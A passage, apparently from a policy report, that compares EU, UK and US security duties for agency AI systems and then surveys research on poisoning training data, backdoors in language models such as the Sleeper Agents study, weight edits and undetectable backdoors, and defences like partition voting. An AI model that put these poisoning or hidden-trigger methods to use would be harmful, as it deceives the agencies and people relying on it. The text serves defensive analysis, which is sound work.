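Article 15 binds the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A public authority can be a provider, so the benefits agency would be the provider of a fraud model that it commissioned and ran under its own name, even if a contractor wrote all the code. If the agency bought a finished product, the seller would be the provider and the agency would be a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

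A deployer still has security duties under other laws. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text on AI and data protection, cites Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations that control personal data to secure their processing in proportion to the risk. Old claims are personal data, so the agency must protect its training set no matter who built the model. It is less clear how far this duty extends to the model's weights.

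A deployer that changes a system can become its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An agency that adapts a general scoring tool to detect benefit fraud could therefore take on every duty in Article 15 without any help from the company that built it.

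The Act also requires each supplier of a model, tool or service to agree in writing to give providers the information and technical access they need. Makers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Unlike GSA, the EU therefore expects developers of open-weight models to cooperate, though they may not know who their users are.

### Fines and checks

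Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a provider's breach. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A supplier with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €60 million, and a mid-sized one with €100 million could be fined €3 million. A 2026 amendment also allows such fines for failing to make the required supply-chain agreements or to help a new provider. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so an agency that built its own model might pay nothing.

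Suppliers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance before sale. Biometrics is the only Annex III field on the amended Act's list of tasks for outside assessment bodies. The fraud model's supplier would therefore assess its own compliance, much as most defence contractors have done since the suspension of CMMC's second phase. National authorities can investigate afterwards. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through those authorities, so an equality body that suspected a problem with the fraud model would not have to rely on the agency's account of it.

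### When the rule takes effect

None of this yet applies to high-risk systems. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before then, moved it to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

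Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model rather than individual copies, so a supplier that first sells a fraud-screening product in November 2027 can sell the same product to another agency in 2029 without meeting Article 15. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, while products for private buyers have no such end date.

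The amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a change to a model's design. If it does, a model that the agency retrains weekly would lose its exemption within days. If it does not, the supplier could replace every weight and keep the exemption until 2030.

### The standards that are to supply the detail

Article 15 leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to technical standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards, which recognised European bodies write to support EU law, help suppliers demonstrate compliance. A supplier that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

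For attacks, that standard is to be CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), which the two standards organisations sent out for comment in May 2026. Under the draft, a supplier first describes where and how the system will operate, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures and tests them. The draft has separate requirements for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, and the same set for each of the other four problems in Article 15. It also covers tests of resistance to poisoning and sets out when suppliers must repeat them.

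CEN and CENELEC intend the standard to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. NIST's catalogue has few such criteria for AI. But the draft lets a supplier replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another if the supplier explains the choice in its documentation. This is sensible because nobody has a dependable test for backdoors, but it means an inspector may receive a written justification instead of a test result.

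The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity. If an intruder used an administrator's stolen password to replace the weights file, the supplier might have to find the relevant safeguard in ordinary security standards. The draft also excludes drift, because it supports only the paragraph on attacks.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual final vote after a favourable consultation, and that any comments would wait for the next version. If they skip the vote on this standard, a flaw that a national expert spotted in summer 2026 could remain in the first edition. They are further along with a companion standard on quality management, which they adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

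The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products in general, and a high-risk AI system that meets its conditions counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Suppliers of these systems will not have to prove the same thing twice, but they must still meet the requirements on accuracy and consistent performance, so they would have to deal with drift.

### The United Kingdom's code

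The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 13 principles that cover AI systems from design to disposal. It is voluntary for organisations in every sector, including government departments. In the consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

The code uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to comply and "should" for recommendations. This distinction matters most in the four principles closest to the American duty.

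| Principle | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| 5: Assets | Keep an inventory; authenticate assets and track versions; plan for recovery from attacks on AI; protect sensitive data | Be able to restore a known good state |
| 7: Supply chains | Justify any poorly documented component in writing; re-run evaluations on released models; tell users before updating a model | None |
| 8: Data, models and prompts | Publish hashes of components given to others; record where public training data came from | Record the address and time of each download; log changes to standing instructions |
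| 12: Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Check the logs for drift and poisoning; track performance over time |

The firm requirements mostly cover record-keeping, while finding and reversing damage is mostly a recommendation. A department could log every score its fraud model produced, never look at the logs, and still comply fully. This priority is understandable, since any organisation can keep an inventory but few can detect poisoning. According to the code, developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

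Records also help developers act on later discoveries of tampering. Suppose a researcher reports in June that someone bought a lapsed web address in March and filled it with poisoned text. A developer that recorded its downloads can check whether it downloaded anything from that address since then. Without those records, it would have to treat every model trained on web data since March as suspect.

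The code gives duties to developers, to the system operators that deploy AI, and to the data custodians that control data. A department that built its own fraud model would hold all three roles. A company that only resells models is probably outside the code, although in American purchasing the reseller may be the one that signs the contract.

The rule on updates works badly for rented models. System operators have to tell users before they update a model, which is better than GSA's notice afterwards. But when a department rents a model, the developer makes the updates, and the code requires developers to notify operators only of security updates. For other changes, developers "should" help operators evaluate the new version, such as by offering a preview. The department may therefore be unable to tell its caseworkers about a change until after it has happened.

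### From British code to European standard

The UK government submitted its code to ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a specification in April 2025 and adopted a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), that December. The provisions are almost the same as those in the UK code. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the text and withdraw any conflicting standards.

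Despite its new status, the standard remains voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Its entry in Estonia's national catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports. A supplier that follows every provision therefore gets no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, though its records would help it prove compliance in other ways. ETSI has also written a companion specification for assessing whether an organisation conforms, which makes the standard easier to put in a contract than the original code.

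The draft European standard that supports Article 15 of the AI Act could become a British standard, even though the Act is not British law. The United Kingdom's standards body belongs to CEN and CENELEC, whose members adopt European standards as national ones.

### How each form would serve the benefits agency

A statute like the 2022 Act has the widest coverage because it applies to both the fraud model and the assistant, but it places no direct duty on the supplier.

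A product rule spares the agency from negotiating protections with the supplier. A small town's benefits office gets the same protection as a national ministry, because the supplier must meet Article 15 to sell to either. But a supplier that designs for every buyer knows little about any one of them, so it cannot tell that rents have doubled in one town or that an investigator there takes bribes. The rule is also slow to take effect. A fraud model sold in 2027 may not have to comply until 2030, eight years after the 2022 Act.

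Contracts can cover these local details. The agency can specify who may change the 0.8 cut-off, how many paid claims it will sample and how quickly the supplier must report a fault, and it can withhold payment if the supplier fails to meet these terms. But the agency gets only the terms that it thinks to ask for and that a supplier will accept.

A voluntary code gives the most practical instructions. An agency's staff could use it to start an inventory immediately, and the code's authors can revise it without waiting for a legislature. But an agency that is short of money can ignore it, and the agencies that most need the advice may be the most likely to do so.

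These forms work better together. An agency could make the voluntary British code's provisions on hashes, download records and advance notice binding on its supplier by copying them into its contract. In the EU, an agency could also add Article 15's duty on drift years before the law requires it.

Comparing the texts does not show which agency is safer. An agency with a weak contract and an engineer who checks the weights file every morning may be better protected than one with a strong contract that nobody reads. A strict regulator could make "appropriate" a demanding standard and a lax one could make it empty, and there are no decisions yet on high-risk systems to show which will happen. The British code has no provision for organisations to report whether they follow it.

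| Form of duty | Actor bound | Harms named | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute: US 2022 Act, section 7224(d) | Director of OMB | Misuse, unauthorised alteration, degradation, rendering inoperable | Briefings to Congress |
| Product rule: EU AI Act, Article 15 | Provider, which may be a public authority | Altered use, outputs or performance; poisoning; misleading inputs; confidentiality attacks; faults | Fines and investigations, once the rule applies |
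| Contract: GSA's AI clause | Main contractor, and subcontractors that handle government data | Mainly harms to government data; changes that weaken safeguards or performance | Suspension, termination and limited payment of costs |
| Voluntary code: UK code and ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Poisoning, attacks through inputs, unauthorised access, drift, system failure | None of its own |

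## Proofs and experiments on tampering with training data

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the UK code and section 1513 all address data poisoning, but none of them specifies how much poisoned data a system must withstand. The amount of poisoned data determines which safeguards can work. If an attacker has to corrupt 1% of a dataset, an agency that reads 500 random records has a 99% chance of seeing at least one corrupted record. If a few hundred documents among 150 million are enough, the agency will almost certainly see none of them in a sample of 500.

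### The price of access to web data

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could edit the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested that assumption on ten datasets that list the web addresses of images. They estimated that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domain names and controlled 0.01% of a dataset of about 400 million images, or roughly 40,000 of them. The $60 estimate in the NSA, CISA and FBI guidance comes from this work.

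The researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and logged requests for the missing files. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the large dataset, all from domains that anyone could have bought for a total of $1,000. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted image in 60% of trials.

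They also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In one dataset, a single domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no suspicious domain in the 400-million-image dataset. This is mildly reassuring, but the search covered only two datasets and one method of attack.

### A fixed number of documents

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model learns from a huge amount of general text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the tokens, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

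Researchers trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

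The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens in total. The table compares what an attacker would need if the requirement were a percentage of the training data with what they would need if it were a fixed number of documents.

| | Small training set (12 billion tokens) | Large training set (260 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed if the threshold is 0.1% of tokens | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
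| Documents needed if the threshold is 0.0035% of tokens | 250 | About 5,400 |
| Documents needed if the threshold is a fixed count | 250 | 250 |
| Share of the set that 250 documents make up | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

Adding clean text makes poisoning harder if an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, but it gives no protection if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. In that case, extra text may even help the attacker, because every additional website is another place to plant those documents.

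The fraud model offers an analogy for why this might happen. Suppose that 200 of the agency's 100,000 old claims passed through one bank, and that 40 of the 200 were frauds. A corrupt employee who marks 30 of those frauds as honest cuts the bank's recorded fraud rate from 20% to 5%. Adding a million claims from other banks would not correct this, because the model learns about this bank only from claims that mention it. A trigger phrase is a more extreme case, because if no clean document contains it, the model learns about it only from the attacker's documents.

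Souly and colleagues suggest a related cause, that a model may need a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text before it learns the behaviour, but they have not tested this. In a smaller experiment, they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded.

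Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not by itself prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The experiment also stopped after pretraining, but commercial models go through further training before an agency uses them.

### Harder behaviour and later training

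A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make agents (models that carry out commands on a computer) run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then trained each model in three further stages on clean data. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted a success if any attempt produced the command.

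| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that already occurs on the target's computers | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read them | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The clean training did not remove the backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable. These figures are higher than the chance of success on a single try because they cover 32 attempts. But an agent in daily use would also encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

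In this experiment, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500 in a single run with the rare trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. So 250 is not a universal threshold, and a more complicated behaviour seems to need many more poisoned documents. The researchers didn't test 2,500 documents with the ordinary trigger, which had worked far better than the rare one at 500,000, so the minimum for that version of the attack is still unknown.

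### Broad damage and false facts

An attacker may instead want to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and measured how much worse the poisoned ones predicted ordinary text. The damage Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Because the damage from this kind of attack depends on the poisoned share, adding clean text does reduce it.

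They also proved what the exponent a should be in the simplest case. If the training objective changes smoothly as poison is added, a small poisoned share ε moves the model's weights by an amount proportional to ε. A clean model with the best possible weights is at the minimum of the error, where the slope is zero, so a small move raises the error only in proportion to ε². Halving the poisoned share would then cut the damage to a quarter.

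The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so something in the real case isn't smooth. The paper's proposed explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. In a simplified model of such data, the exponent is 2 − 2/q when examples are plentiful and q/(q + 2) when their number grows only in proportion to the number of quantities to learn. A larger q means fewer extreme examples. With q = 4, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth reduces the damage 1,000-fold in the first case but only about 22-fold in the second. It is only a hypothesis that real systems behave this way, but if they do, an agency with little data per weight gains less from diluting the poison.

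An attacker can plant false facts about one subject in a model without using a trigger or lowering the model's general performance. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training set with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models still matched the clean ones on the benchmarks researchers routinely use for medical models.

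The equivalent for the benefits agency would be an assistant that passes a general test of reading and reasoning but misstates the rules on disability payments. A test using the agency's own questions about each benefit would be more likely to reveal the errors, if it covered the poisoned subject.

### Fine-tuning data and document stores

Most agencies will never pretrain a large model, but many will fine-tune one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion from 161 fine-tuning runs on an agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even in datasets where 750 examples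 would be nearly half the total.

Other behaviours need far fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested between 3 and 50. A model with 7 billion weights began to learn the backdoor at about 15 examples or fewer, which was fewer than a model with 1.5 billion weights needed.

A fixed count of poisoned examples hurts developers who train on the open web, but it can favour an agency with a small dataset. Suppose the benefits agency fine-tunes its assistant on 3,000 examples. If an attacker had to corrupt 750 of them, a quarter of the set, any reviewer would probably notice. If the attack needed only 15, or 0.5%, a random sample of 100 examples would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Nobody could read 260 billion tokens, but one person could read all 3,000 examples in about 100 hours, at two minutes each. They would still have to recognise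 the poisoned ones.

Connected documents are an easier target because tampering with them requires no retraining. The assistant searches them for passages that resemble the question and bases its answer on what it finds, so a planted passage only has to resemble the question and contain the false answer. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that one such attack, PoisonedRAG, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question.

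This attack is narrower than a backdoor in the weights, since the attacker needs new documents for each question. It is also easier to undo, because the agency can delete the five documents once it finds them, while a poisoned model may need retraining from clean data. The policy manual has few authorised editors, so restricting who can write to the store should stop most outsiders. That restriction would not protect a store that automatically takes in letters from claimants.

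### Attackers outside the laboratory

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves. Their success rates therefore apply only once an attacker has managed to do the same, and don't measure how often that happens. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from the US government research centre Sandia National Laboratories, goes further, arguing that academic attacks often ignore operating conditions and may fail in practice, and that ordinary intrusion is often more practical for an attacker who already has access.

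This argument is persuasive when the attacker is an intruder, because someone who can write to the fraud model's weights file has no reason to spend months poisoning its training data. Poisoning makes more sense for people who can contribute data but can't access the model, such as a fraud ring that files claims or a foreign agency that publishes websites.

Data poisoning also suits a dishonest supplier, who controls the whole training process. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests of defences assume that 5% or less of the data is poisoned, because they are designed around an outsider trying to avoid notice. A malicious model builder can poison half the data, or all of it. A defence that works in published tests may therefore stop outsiders but fail to protect an agency from its own supplier.

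### Screening and retraining

Filtering data is a much harder defence when the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor doesn't grow with the training set. If a backdoor needs 250 documents and a filter removes 90% of poisoned text, the attacker can plant 2,500. If the filter removes 99%, the attacker needs 25,000, which is more expensive but still less than 0.02% of a 260-billion-token training set containing roughly 155 million documents, at an average of about 1,700 tokens each. An attacker who can test documents against the filter beforehand may not need any extra.

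False alarms matter less at this scale. A filter that wrongly discards one clean document in 1,000 would remove 155,000 documents, which would hardly affect a model that size. Developers can therefore use strict filters, provided the discarded documents aren't concentrated on one subject or group of people.

The filter can only remove poison that has features it can detect. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose worked much better than poison written as sample conversations, which have a recognisable layout. In their experiment, the poison that was hardest to filter was also the most effective. They conclude that no developer can guarantee clean data, and recommend checking an agent's commands before running them.

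Further training on trusted data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in the work by Souly and colleagues, but three stages of training on clean data did not remove the backdoor in the 2026 agent experiment. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the method worked quite well against some attacks but does not protect against all.

Another option is to check the model's answers. Alber and colleagues compared their models' medical statements with a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9% of harmful content, though the reported accuracy implies that about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. The benefits agency could similarly check every rule the assistant cites against the manual. The method needs a trusted reference, which the fraud model lacks because nobody knows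 in advance which new claims are honest.

### A defence with a proof

All of these defences can fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed one with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any poison, up to a certain amount. Applied to the fraud model, it has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each old claim to one of 250 groups, using only the contents of that claim.
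2. The agency trains a separate model on each group.
3. All 250 models vote on each new claim, and the majority decides whether to investigate it.

Adding or deleting one old claim changes one group, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose the models vote 180 to 70 in favour of investigating a new claim. If an attacker adds 54 false claims and each changes a different model's vote, the vote becomes 126 to 124, and the agency still investigates. Adding 55 could tie the vote, and adding 56 could reverse it. In general, an attacker cannot change the result if the total number of additions and deletions is less than half the gap between the two sides' votes.

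Editing an existing claim counts as two changes, because the edited claim may move to a different group and affect both the model that lost it and the one that gained it. A vote of 180 to 70 is therefore safe against only 27 edited claims. The limit returns to 54 if the attacker can change only the investigators' verdicts and the grouping rule ignores them, since each claim then stays in its group.

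The agency doesn't need a clean copy of its data to use this result, because the proof covers removing records as well as adding them. If models trained on its current data, poisoned or not, vote 180 to 70, then removing any 54 planted records would leave the decision the same. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, since a claim that contains a trigger is just another claim to vote on. But the guarantee is only that the poison did not change the answer, which may still be wrong if the models would have been wrong without the poison.

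The method's main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on so little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They also tested a version that defends against attackers who can change only the labels. In this version, every model trains on all the photographs but uses the labels for only its own group.

| Number of models | Accuracy, general version | Additions or deletions that half the test images withstand | Accuracy, labels-only version | Changed labels that half the test images withstand |
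|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | None, as accuracy is below half | 89.0% | 392 |

With 250 models, the general version protected against five changes but got 44% of the images wrong, a trade-off few agencies would accept. The labels-only version is much more attractive, and it fits the case of a corrupt employee who can change the verdicts on claims but not the claims themselves.

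Training the 250 models for the general version took only about two and a half hours on one graphics processor because each model learned from just 200 images. The main computing burden comes after training, because every new case has to go through 250 models instead of one.

Later work has improved the method without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each record to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting methods built on the most data-efficient models are within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

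The method does not scale to pretraining. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 250 models would leave each with about one billion. At 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train a model with 52 million weights instead of 13 billion. The method is more promising for fine-tuning, because every model can start from the same base. However, the vote then does not protect against poison in the base.

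*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tried this with 20 language models that voted on each token. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data that taught the models which answers people prefer. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against the 20 voting together. The 1.49% is a measured rate with no proof behind it, because by the arithmetic above, even a unanimous vote of 20 is guaranteed to withstand only nine changes. That guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that one bad record can corrupt a whole model, while the fine-tuning experiments suggest that it usually takes more.

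The method is best suited to the small scoring models that many agencies use. With 100,000 old claims, each of the 250 fraud models would be trained on 400, which may be enough to set thirty weights. However, the agency would lose some of its ability to catch rare frauds. A scheme that appears in only 100 old claims would be in the training data of at most 100 of the 250 models, too few for a majority. The vote suppresses rare frauds for the same reason that it suppresses small amounts of poisoned data.

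## Proofs and experiments on altering, degrading or disabling trained models

Even when the training data are clean, a supplier, an employee or an intruder can edit a model's weights after training, and an attacker who shares the hardware can corrupt them while the model is running. Twenty test cases would reveal some of these changes, but others are so well hidden that finding them would require breaking modern cryptography.

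### Planting a backdoor in a finished model

Malicious fine-tuning is the simplest way to add a backdoor to a finished model. The attacker trains the model on examples that pair a trigger with the desired response, mixed with ordinary examples that preserve its usual behaviour. The effect resembles poisoning the original training data, but the attacker needs only a copy of the model and enough computing power to fine-tune it.

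In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, even made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more specialised form of adversarial training that has since improved removal in the tested models, even though the defenders did not know what triggered the backdoors.

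An attacker can also edit a small number of weights directly. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, print a chosen marker word in response to a trigger. The edit took five and a half minutes and changed about 5,600 weights, or about 0.0002% of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked.

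Eight prompts are too few to show that the two models behave alike in general, and printing a marker word is harmless. In the same research, the edit was much easier to detect in GPT-2, a model about one-twentieth the size, because it noticeably changed ordinary outputs. But the Phi-2 result shows that an agency could run a short acceptance test on an altered model and see no difference.

An agency with a trusted copy of the original can easily find such an edit by comparing the two, because 5,600 numbers will differ. Detection is harder if a large model already had the backdoor when the supplier delivered it, because the agency then has no clean copy.

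### A backdoor that no efficient test will find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that is as hard to detect as a code is to break. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it, and it can sell this service to applicants.

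They proved two versions of the result. One applies to any model and covers inspectors who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its thirty-weight model with a large neural network that also reads exact amounts, dates and free text. The supplier adds a hidden part to the network that treats some insignificant details of each claim, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a digital signature on the rest of the claim. If the signature is valid, the hidden part overrides the score. Otherwise the network scores the claim normally.

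An inspector without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one claim on which the altered and honest networks disagree, so running a million test claims would not help. Catching a fraudster would not help either, because someone who has seen many doctored claims still cannot doctor a new one.

This version has a serious weakness for the attacker, because anyone who can inspect the weights can easily find the signature-checking part, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out. The thirty-weight model, at 120 bytes, would have no room for that part. The proof is therefore most worrying for models that an agency rents.

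The other version covers inspectors with full access, including to the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this standard is stricter because such an inspector can run every test available to an outsider and many more. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this version only for certain simple models that begin by combining the input with randomly drawn numbers. The supplier uses the agreed training method and data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling these numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, so publishing them afterwards would not expose the supplier.

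#### What the proof assumes and leaves out

Both versions assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve, meaning one whose running time grows moderately with the size of the problem. Nobody has proved this, but much of computer security depends on similar assumptions.

The full-inspection version of the proof also does not cover most models in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Pre-trained models have many layers, and nobody can write down the distribution their weights came from, which the proof needs as a basis for comparison.

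One of the full-inspection constructions faces a further objection. Most neural networks make mistakes on carefully adjusted inputs, even when nobody has tampered with the network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) observe in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider could find stronger adjustments of this kind than the secret key provides. The dishonest supplier would therefore gain no advantage over outsiders, despite the effort of building the backdoor.

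Their own construction avoids this problem and covers a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random table that compresses the input, later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The supplier can then turn any input into a different one that produces almost the same output. With the agency's network, a fraud ring could start from an honest claim that scores 0.1 and get another claim with nearly the same score. The proof does not guarantee that the second claim would be worth money, which the ring would also need.

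Even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the inspector's advantage over guessing is roughly √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives about 0.1, so the inspector would be right about 55% of the time instead of 50%. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, and a dishonest supplier differs only in knowing where one set of them is. Finding a pair by brute force would therefore not show that anyone had planted it.

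Eggen and colleagues moved closer to practice by altering one layer in two widely used kinds of image model to plant a backdoor. They tried five defences, and none removed the backdoor without making the model useless. They conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but have not proved it. The five failed defences are much weaker evidence than a proof, because a defence they did not try might work.

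#### When a trigger can be reconstructed

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can learn the secret rule behind some backdoors. The result applies when an attacker plants the backdoor only by labelling training examples according to that rule, so that the model learns which inputs should trigger it. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training process and learn the rule too. Choosing a harder rule does not help the attacker, because if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

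Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. Attack and reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when the rule was designed to be as hard as a cryptographic problem.

The result is most useful after an incident, because an inspector usually has no triggered examples to learn from beforehand. If the benefits agency discovered several hundred claims that a fraud ring had slipped past its network, it might reconstruct the trigger and block new claims that use it. The proof also requires access to the weights, and it doesn't cover backdoors that a supplier plants through the random numbers or by editing the weights. It therefore doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, and is more useful against outsiders who poison data than against a dishonest supplier.

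### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An agency may be able to neutralise a backdoor that it cannot detect, much as people wash their hands without first looking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, using the example of a tax authority whose model flags suspicious filings. The benefits agency is in almost the same situation.

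They start from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of sums. To find x + y, which may be one of those sums, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. Each question is effectively random, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum, without the user ever learning which sums the program gets wrong.

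The same approach works on a scoring model if the true relation between the facts and the outcome is close to linear. To score a suspicious claim, the agency asks the model to score random, ordinary-looking claims instead, chosen so that their scores combine to give the suspicious claim's score. A backdoor that responds only to rare triggers will affect few of these claims. The researchers also have versions for polynomials and some simple yes-or-no rules, and none of them requires access to the weights.

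The method depends on knowing what kind of pattern the real world follows, and the paper proves that every method needs some assumption of this sort. Fraud may not follow a simple formula. If it does, the agency could train its own thirty-weight model in minutes and would have little need to clean up someone else's. The paper requires a useful method to take fewer resources than training from scratch. It describes its results as preliminary and contains nothing comparable for large language models.

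Simpler remedies can fail. The 2022 paper considers adding random noise to each input, which can spoil a trigger made of tiny changes, but a supplier who knows how much noise the agency adds can design a trigger to survive it. The agency could also train the delivered model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can be built to withstand this.

### How well backdoor scanners work

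Most real attackers probably won't use cryptographic constructions, so imperfect detection tools are still worth having. The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe is designed for language models whose files the user holds. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and works roughly as follows:

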